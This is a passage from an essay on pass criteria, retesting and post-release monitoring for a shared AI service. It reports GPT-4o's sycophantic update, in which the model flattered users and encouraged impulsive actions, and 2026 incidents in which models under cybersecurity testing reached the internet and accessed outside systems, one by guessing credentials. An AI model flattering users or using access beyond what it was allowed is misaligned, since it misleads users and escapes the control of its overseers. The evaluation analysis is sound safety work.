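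Suppose the provider wants a single verdict that all 200 deployments are below 1%, and the service passes only if every deployment passes. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) showed that this needs no correction for multiple tests. One of its examples is upholstery fabric, which must meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. If the buyer tests each property with a 5% risk of a false pass and accepts the fabric only when it passes every test, the overall risk is also at most 5%. To be accepted, a fabric that isn't fire resistant has to pass the fire test by luck, and the other tests can only give it more chances to fail. The risk is highest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are very good.

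The evaluator may give each customer a separate verdict. If 100 deployments each have a failure rate of exactly 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tests, so about five will pass wrongly. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% by 200, which leaves 0.025% for each deployment. Each deployment must then complete 826 tests without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.00025.

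A less demanding aim is to limit the share of passes that are wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the 200 deployments from the strongest evidence to the weakest. For each one, it calculates the probability of a result at least that good if the true failure rate were 1%. It then finds the lowest-ranked deployment for which this probability is no more than 5% × k/200, where k is its rank, and passes that deployment and all those ranked above it. If 180 deployments have equally long runs without a failure, the limit is 5% × 180/200 = 4.5%, so each needs 309 tests to pass.

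| Claim | Clean tests per deployment | Total for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployment is below 1% (one verdict) | 299 | 59,800 |
| Separate verdicts, with less than a 5% chance of any false pass | 826 | 165,200 |
| Separate verdicts, with at most 5% of passes wrong on average | 309, if 180 have clean runs | 61,800 |

With 180 passes, the last rule could wrongly approve an average of nine deployments. This may be good enough if the products draft marketing emails, or if the provider only wants to know which customers need a closer look, but not if one wrong pass could kill a patient.

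*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes a fixed limit on total risk from one that grows with the number of cases people act on. A provider that can tolerate only one wrong approval needs a fixed limit, because a limit on the share of wrong approvals would allow more of them as the number of approvals grew.

A correction is also necessary when any one of several successes would be enough to pass. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), explains that a drug trial with several independent chances of success has a higher risk of a false positive. Retesting creates the same problem. A deployment with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing one run of 299 tests, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five runs.

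The same correction applies when the provider tries several configurations and keeps the best. If it tests 20 versions of a filter and releases one that passes, that version must pass 597 tests without a failure instead of 299. With fewer configurations, the correction can make little difference. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) chose between two compressed versions of a model, and the results with and without the correction differed by a median of about 1 percentage point.

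If every deployment must pass, a good service may fail. In the FDA's example, a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures has only a 64% chance of success on both. If each of 200 deployments fails just once in 10,000 requests, each has a 97% chance of passing all 299 tests, but the chance that all 200 pass is about 0.25%.

The evaluator can reduce this problem by running more tests and allowing a few failures. Two failures in 628 tests still support a failure rate below 1%, and there is about a 99% chance that all 200 of these good deployments would pass. The service would need 125,600 tests, about twice as many as before. Keeping the shorter runs and accepting weaker evidence for each deployment would require fewer tests. The FDA rejects the equivalent shortcut for drugs because weaker evidence on each measure makes it harder to tell whether the drug improves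 every critical aspect of the disease.

### Weighting severity

A wrong dose and an unnecessary refusal are both failures, but they shouldn't count equally. One solution is to weight each kind of failure and limit the total, but the verdict can then depend on a weight that somebody had to guess. Suppose an update prevents 300 unnecessary refusals and causes two additional wrong doses in every 10,000 answers. If a refusal counts as 1 point and a wrong dose as 100, the update lowers the total by 100 points, but if a wrong dose counts as 200, the update raises the total by 100 points.

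Drug trials have a similar problem with composite endpoints, which combine several outcomes into one. The FDA describes a kidney trial that counted whichever of three events came first: a doubling in the blood level of a waste product, end-stage kidney disease or death. The first event was a doubling in 52% of cases and death in 29%. The FDA warns that a drug may improve a composite result mainly through the least important outcome, and could even make a more important one worse. It therefore wants to see the result for each outcome.

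Setting a separate limit for each level of severity avoids much of this difficulty. The clinic could allow unnecessary refusals in up to 5% of answers, unclear or incomplete information in up to 1%, and wrong doses or missed emergencies in less than 0.1%. Confirming that the service meets the last limit already takes about 3,000 tests with no such errors, so if the clinic needs a stricter one, it should keep the model from writing doses at all. Weights are still useful for choosing between two versions that both meet the limits.

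### Customers who won't disclose their configuration

Some customers will refuse to show their system prompts or list their tools, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The evaluator can't ignore these customers, because refusing would then be an easy way to avoid failing. Suppose two of 20 randomly chosen customers refuse and the other 18 pass. If the evaluator counts the refusals as passes, the results are consistent with up to 26 failing deployments among the 200. Counting them as failures raises the limit to 54. The evaluator should report both numbers and base the decision on the higher one.

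A customer that won't show its configuration may still provide a test account. The evaluator can then test the product from outside and get a fingerprint of the configuration from the customer's software. The fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the configuration does, so the evaluator can approve the tested version without reading its configuration. This method won't reveal a rarely used tool that the tests never trigger, so it isn't enough for a product that can move money.

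If the customer refuses this too, the provider can offer it only a standard configuration that uses the provider's own filter and has no tools or outside documents. Otherwise, the customer should not get approval.

### Approving a class of configurations

When many customers use the service in much the same way, testing each one is often unnecessary. The evaluator can instead approve a class of configurations, such as products that help staff write text, have no tools and read no documents from outsiders. A new customer whose configuration fits the class can start without a separate test.

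Setting pass criteria for a class of configurations works best when software can check whether a configuration belongs to the class, and when the settings that define the class also determine most of the risk. It is easy to check whether a product has a tool, but not whether a clinic's leaflets are accurate, so clinics make a poor class. The written conditions for membership are assumptions of use, and the provider has to enforce them.

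The evaluator should test a random sample from the class, plus the most dangerous configurations the rules allow. If 59 random configurations all pass, the result supports a claim that fewer than 5% of the configurations in the class would fail, but it doesn't show that every configuration is safe. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026), a study of software that sends each request to a cheaper or more expensive model, similarly argues that a low average loss or a formal threshold doesn't establish that a system is suitable for high-stakes decisions or fair to every group. Class approval therefore best suits uses where mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

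### Would worst-case rules fail every useful service?

A service with 200 customers will almost certainly have at least one bad deployment. If one bad deployment were enough to fail the whole service, almost no large provider would pass, and customers with safe products would lose a useful tool because of someone else's mistake.

Some evidence suggests that strict criteria reject most configurations. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a method that keeps a model's error rate below a target by letting it decline to answer when it is uncertain. At strict targets, three versions of the method certified only 51, 72 and 80 of 716 configurations, or 7% to 11%. Many of the models were small, so newer services might do better.

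The results differed greatly by task. For structured data, the method certified configurations that rarely had to decline. For a set of open-ended factual questions with an 80% error rate, it certified none, even with a target as loose as 20%. A single verdict on the model would have hidden this difference, so it makes more sense to approve the model for structured data and reject it for factual questions.

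The evaluator can likewise limit approval of the invented service to particular uses and configurations. Samwald and colleagues also say that if a systemic risk is unacceptable, a company can restrict the model through its licence or usage rules instead of withdrawing it, and can give access only to vetted users at first.

The objection still has force in at least three situations. First, if a shared component leaks one customer's data to another, restricting the clinic's use won't protect the bank. The provider has to switch off or repair the component for everyone, however useful it is.

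Second, restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. If the clinic's assistant gives worse answers to patients who write in limited English, the clinic could pass by not letting those patients use the assistant. These patients may also find it hardest to get help by phone.

Third, a failure rate doesn't show whether patients would be better off without the assistant. A patient with a question at 3 a.m. may otherwise get no answer, or follow worse advice from a website. If the evaluator has evidence that the assistant reduces harm compared with what patients do now, a fixed limit may be too strict. The provider's belief that its product is useful doesn't count as evidence of this.

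### A verdict on the invented service

Suppose the evaluator divides the 200 customers into six groups: five clinics; 15 banks, insurers and letting agents; five employers that screen applicants; 20 schools; 147 businesses with simple writing tools for staff; and eight customers that won't disclose their configurations.

The first 45 could do the most harm, so each gets its own test and verdict. Dividing the 5% risk of a false pass by 45 means that a 1% limit takes 677 clean tests. The employers have a different limit because even careful recruiters disagree about who is suitable. For the writing tools, the evaluator tests a random sample of 30. These are the criteria and the invented results:

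| Criterion | Limit set in advance | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled failure rate | Below 0.5% | 60 failures in 30,000 requests (0.20%, with an upper limit of 0.25%) | Yes |
| Each clinic, bank, insurer, letting agent and school | Serious failures below 1% | 39 clean runs; four wrong doses at one clinic | Not at that clinic |
| Each employer | Wrongly rejects at most 15% of suitable applicants | 10% at each, with an upper limit of about 12% | Yes |
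| Share of failing writing tools | At most 10% | None of 30, so at most 12 of 147 (8%) | Yes |
| Worst type of use | Moderate failures in at most 2% of answers | 3.1% at the clinics, below 1% elsewhere | Not for clinics |
| Joint failure | All five employers reject at most 0.5% of suitable applicants | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | No |
| Transfer of attacks | No attack works on more than one of four reference deployments | One attack on the document reader works on three | Not with the document reader |
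| Isolation | No breach, and a valid test on every route | No leaks found, but one reseller's route was inconclusive | Not on that route |
| Usefulness | Refuses at most 5% of harmless requests | 2% | Yes |

The employers show why the criteria need to include joint failure. Each of them meets its own limit comfortably, but together they shut out four times as many suitable applicants as the criteria allow. The evaluator reaches these decisions:

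| Customers | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 5 | May draft replies for a doctor to check, but may not answer patients directly. The clinic with the wrong doses must find and fix the cause first. |
| Banks, insurers and letting agents | 15 | May use the service without the document reader until the provider repairs it and it passes new attacks. |
| Employers | 5 | May summarise CVs for staff who also read the originals, but may not score or reject applicants. |
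| Schools | 20 | Approved in the configurations tested. |
| Writing tools on routes with valid tests | 138 | Approved as a class, as long as staff read the text before using it. |
| Writing tools on the inconclusive route | 9 | No approval until a valid isolation test finds no leak. |
| Customers that won't disclose | 8 | No approval, unless they switch to the standard writing configuration on a route with a valid test. |

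The evaluator should also check whether the doctors' reviews work. It could put some wrong doses into draft replies in a test account and count how many the doctors catch. If they approve most drafts without reading them, the clinics' restriction offers little protection.

Of the 200 customers, 158 get approval, 25 get it with restrictions and 17 have to wait. If the pooled rate had been the only criterion, all 200 would have passed, including the clinic that gave wrong doses. A single verdict that required every deployment to pass would have rejected all 200, including the 20 schools that met every criterion that applied to them.

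## Keeping the verdict valid after release

The verdict on the invented service applies to the components and configurations as tested, and the provider will probably change something within weeks. Before release, the evaluator should write down which changes would invalidate which parts of the verdict. The provider also needs a way to detect faults that the retests miss.

### Which changes end a verdict

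| Change | What no longer holds | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Nearly every result for customers who move to it | Shared tests, reference deployments, joint failure, attacks |
| Changed filter | Results on refusals and attacks, on every route that uses the filter | Harmful and harmless requests on those routes, plus old and new attacks |
| New tool at one customer | That customer's verdict, or its place in an approved class | That deployment, including attacks through the tool |
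| First customer of a new type | Nothing for existing customers, but the new one has no verdict | Its deployment, and joint failure if its end users also deal with existing customers |
| New servers, routing or caching | The assumption that a request gets equally good answers wherever it runs | The same requests on every route, plus the isolation tests |

It is easy to forget the last row, because such a change leaves the model, the filter and every customer's instructions alone.

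A verdict can also go out of date when the provider changes nothing, because attackers find new methods and a clinic's leaflets get older, so it needs an expiry date. According to Samwald and colleagues, companies that sign the EU Code must reassess their safety frameworks (their documents on managing systemic risks) at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market. A year also seems a reasonable maximum for a verdict on the invented service.

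### Retesting an update

When the provider updates a shared component, the evaluator first reruns the tests that depend only on shared components, once for each combination in use. The evaluator then tests a fixed panel of reference deployments, which are test copies of customers' products. The panel should cover every type of customer and every hosting route.

The panel is most useful if the old and new versions get the same cases. Suppose it has 2,000 cases, of which the old version fails 40 and the new one 55. Judging by the totals alone, the difference could be chance. But suppose a case-by-case comparison shows that the new version fixed three old failures and introduced 18 new ones. If the update had made no difference, each of those 21 cases would have been equally likely to get better or worse, and the chance of at least 18 getting worse would be about 1 in 1,300.

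The evaluator can keep most of the cases for comparison and replace some with new ones each time, so that the provider's engineers don't fix only the cases they know.

The provider should then release the update to a few customers. The writing tools are fairly safe to start with, but they don't use the document reader, so they can't reveal a fault in it. A second group could include some banks whose staff check every result.

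A trial with a few users can still lead to the wrong conclusion if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch in April 2025, OpenAI's test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

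People may well give high ratings to a model that flatters them. Patients at the clinics may likewise prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one, so a trial there should count the errors doctors find in draft replies as well as patients' ratings.

OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem in combination. The evaluator should therefore test the finished update, even if its parts have already passed.

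OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The invented provider should also keep the old version ready and rehearse the rollback before it needs one urgently.

Customers may also want to stay on an old version until they have tested its replacement, as the clinic did with the March model. But they keep the old version's weaknesses while they do, so the provider should announce an end date that gives them enough time to run their own tests.

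### How much change calls for a full retest

The provider can require a full retest for every new model version and for any change that lets the model do something it couldn't do before, such as send money. For smaller updates, the panel results can determine whether a full retest is needed. It would be needed if any reference deployment had a new serious failure, or if a case-by-case comparison showed that results had worsened by more than an agreed amount.

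The EU Code has a similar arrangement for systemic risks. Companies run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they choose and must justify. Trigger points can depend on time, computing power, who has access or what the model can do. The results can lead to a broader or full assessment.

The evaluator should compare each update with the version that last passed the full tests, as well as with the previous version. Suppose the pooled failure rate starts at 0.2% and each of ten updates adds 0.05 percentage points. In 30,000 requests, the first update would raise expected failures from 60 to 75, which is easy to dismiss as chance. After the tenth, the rate would be 0.7%, above the 0.5% limit in the pass criteria, even though no update had looked much worse than the one before it.

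### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider can make its service worse for many customers without releasing a new model. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic divided work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

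The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic released at about the same time. This code exposed a fault in other software that sometimes dropped the most likely token from the choices. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding that fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

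The faults affected some customers more than others, depending on which service hosted the model they used. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. Two businesses using the same model could therefore have given Anthropic accurate but contradictory reports.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. On 9 September, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a public notice that dated the first fault to 5 August and said Anthropic had rolled out a fix. According to the later postmortem, the rollout was complete on Anthropic's own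 platform and Google's only by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. An evaluator who checks a fix on one route can't assume that it has reached the others.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. This is the company's own account, and it concerns poor quality rather than known injuries, but a wrong token in a written dose could be dangerous.

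The company said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service. The invented provider could do the same with its panel, but it should send the requests independently. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, 373 independent requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Requests from a single conversation may all go to the same correct server, in which case the test would miss the problem.

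### Why separate customers notice late

Suppose each of the 200 customers handles 1,000 requests a week and normally gets complaints about 2% of them. A shared fault then spoils 0.8% of answers, and half of those lead to a complaint, so each customer's weekly complaints rise from about 20 to 24. Since the number normally varies by four or five from week to week, a customer would need about 11 weeks of records to be fairly sure something had changed.

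Across all customers, weekly complaints rise from about 4,000 to 4,800, when they normally vary by only about 63. Someone who could see the total would notice the increase on the first day. But people complain to the business whose product they use, so the provider may never hear about the increase.

The provider can look for faults itself by sending test requests through the live service and watching for sudden changes in traffic. This is quick, but the provider often can't tell whether an answer to a real user was right. Reading more conversations would help, but it would give end users less privacy. The same tradeoff arises when the provider looks for misuse spread across accounts.

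Customers could instead send weekly totals without any conversations. To hide its exact total from the provider, each customer can add a random number, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 10. The provider then can't tell whether a particular customer had 20 complaints or 30. The random numbers mostly cancel out when the provider adds up the totals from 200 customers, and the 800 additional complaints are still about five times the combined variation. The protection weakens over time, though, because averaging a year of reports would reveal a customer's usual level quite accurately.

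A common reporting channel lets customers describe faults that nobody thought to count. Suppose the doctors at each of five clinics catch two wrong doses of the same medicine in a month. No patient is harmed, and each clinic may treat its two near misses as bad luck, but ten near misses suggest a shared cause. The channel works only if customers report near misses, which they are more likely to do if the provider removes their names before sharing the reports with other customers.

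For the most serious uses, the provider can also organise an evaluation across sites. It sends every clinic the same test procedure, and each clinic applies it to its own records and returns only the number of errors of each kind. This tests the service on real cases without moving the records. It takes more work, because the clinics need doctors to mark the right answers and must all define an error the same way. The provider should keep the results separate by site, since the sepsis model showed how much one hospital can differ from another.

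None of these totals can measure joint failure, so the evaluator still has to run identical cases through all five employers' products.

I would start with live tests and a reporting channel, which take the least work, and add weekly totals once customers trust the arrangement. An evaluation across sites is worth the effort for the clinics, but probably not for businesses that draft marketing emails.

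### What the Code asks for after release

The EU Code requires signatories to monitor models already on the market and to take serious incidents into account, again only for systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues recognise that cooperating with downstream providers may involve agreements to share information while protecting anything sensitive.

A company must review its framework ahead of schedule if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate. Such grounds include serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or another company's similar ones, that suggest a systemic risk is no longer acceptable. The company must give the AI Office any updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

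The Code also warns that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. Companies therefore need to keep records before anything goes wrong.

### One testing firm and four AI companies

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests models for several AI developers before release. In 2026, models from four of its clients reached the internet during its tests and entered outside organisations' systems. The clients were in much the same position as the invented provider's customers, because they relied on one firm's test environments and each saw only its own runs.

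Statements by the companies and press reports give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| May | Google's incidents |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its test records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents |
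| 4 August | OpenAI discloses |
| 5 August | Meta discloses |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular, which confirms that the July disclosure concerned the same firm. It dates the earliest incident to April, whereas Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) dates all four companies' incidents to May. Anthropic's date is the better evidence for its own tests.

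OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July and told it about related incidents at other companies. The date of Meta's disclosure comes from a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026).

It is less clear when Meta and Google first knew. Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* reports that an Irregular spokesperson said all relevant companies had heard by late July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected the incidents itself in July. Both accounts may be true, but they don't show whether Google found the incidents before Irregular told it.

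These incidents could be counted as one fault or several. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the incidents disclosed later had the same underlying cause as Anthropic's, and that the problem came from a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios, all with unintended internet access, so the access problem was wider than the one scenario that Irregular emphasises.

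The problem was hard to find from one client's records. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents, so reading 1,000 runs at random would have given about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had just disclosed a separate incident. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection until then. Once Anthropic told Irregular, OpenAI heard within two days.

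The public had to wait much longer. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. By mid-August, Irregular had published its account, which it said it had held until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, though Google had not yet done so. Google confirmed its incidents seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, once The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google's reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

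That may justify leaving out some details, but it is a poor reason to let outsiders think there were only three cases. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, had grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases by 10 August. It omitted Google's, which shows the limit of a common channel that depends on public disclosures. Irregular could have said how many clients were affected without naming them. By its own account, it had fixed the problem before the first disclosure, so publishing the number would not have exposed an unfixed weakness.

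SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that clients should be able to find out months later whether their tests ran through a faulty set-up. It compares the record this would require to a receipt.

The invented provider could keep such a receipt for every request, recording the time and the version of each component that handled it, but not the text. Suppose it discovers that the document reader has been dropping the margins of uploaded files for nine days. It could use the receipts to tell the recruiter which CVs to read again. Without them, it could only warn every customer that uses the reader that some recent answers may be wrong.
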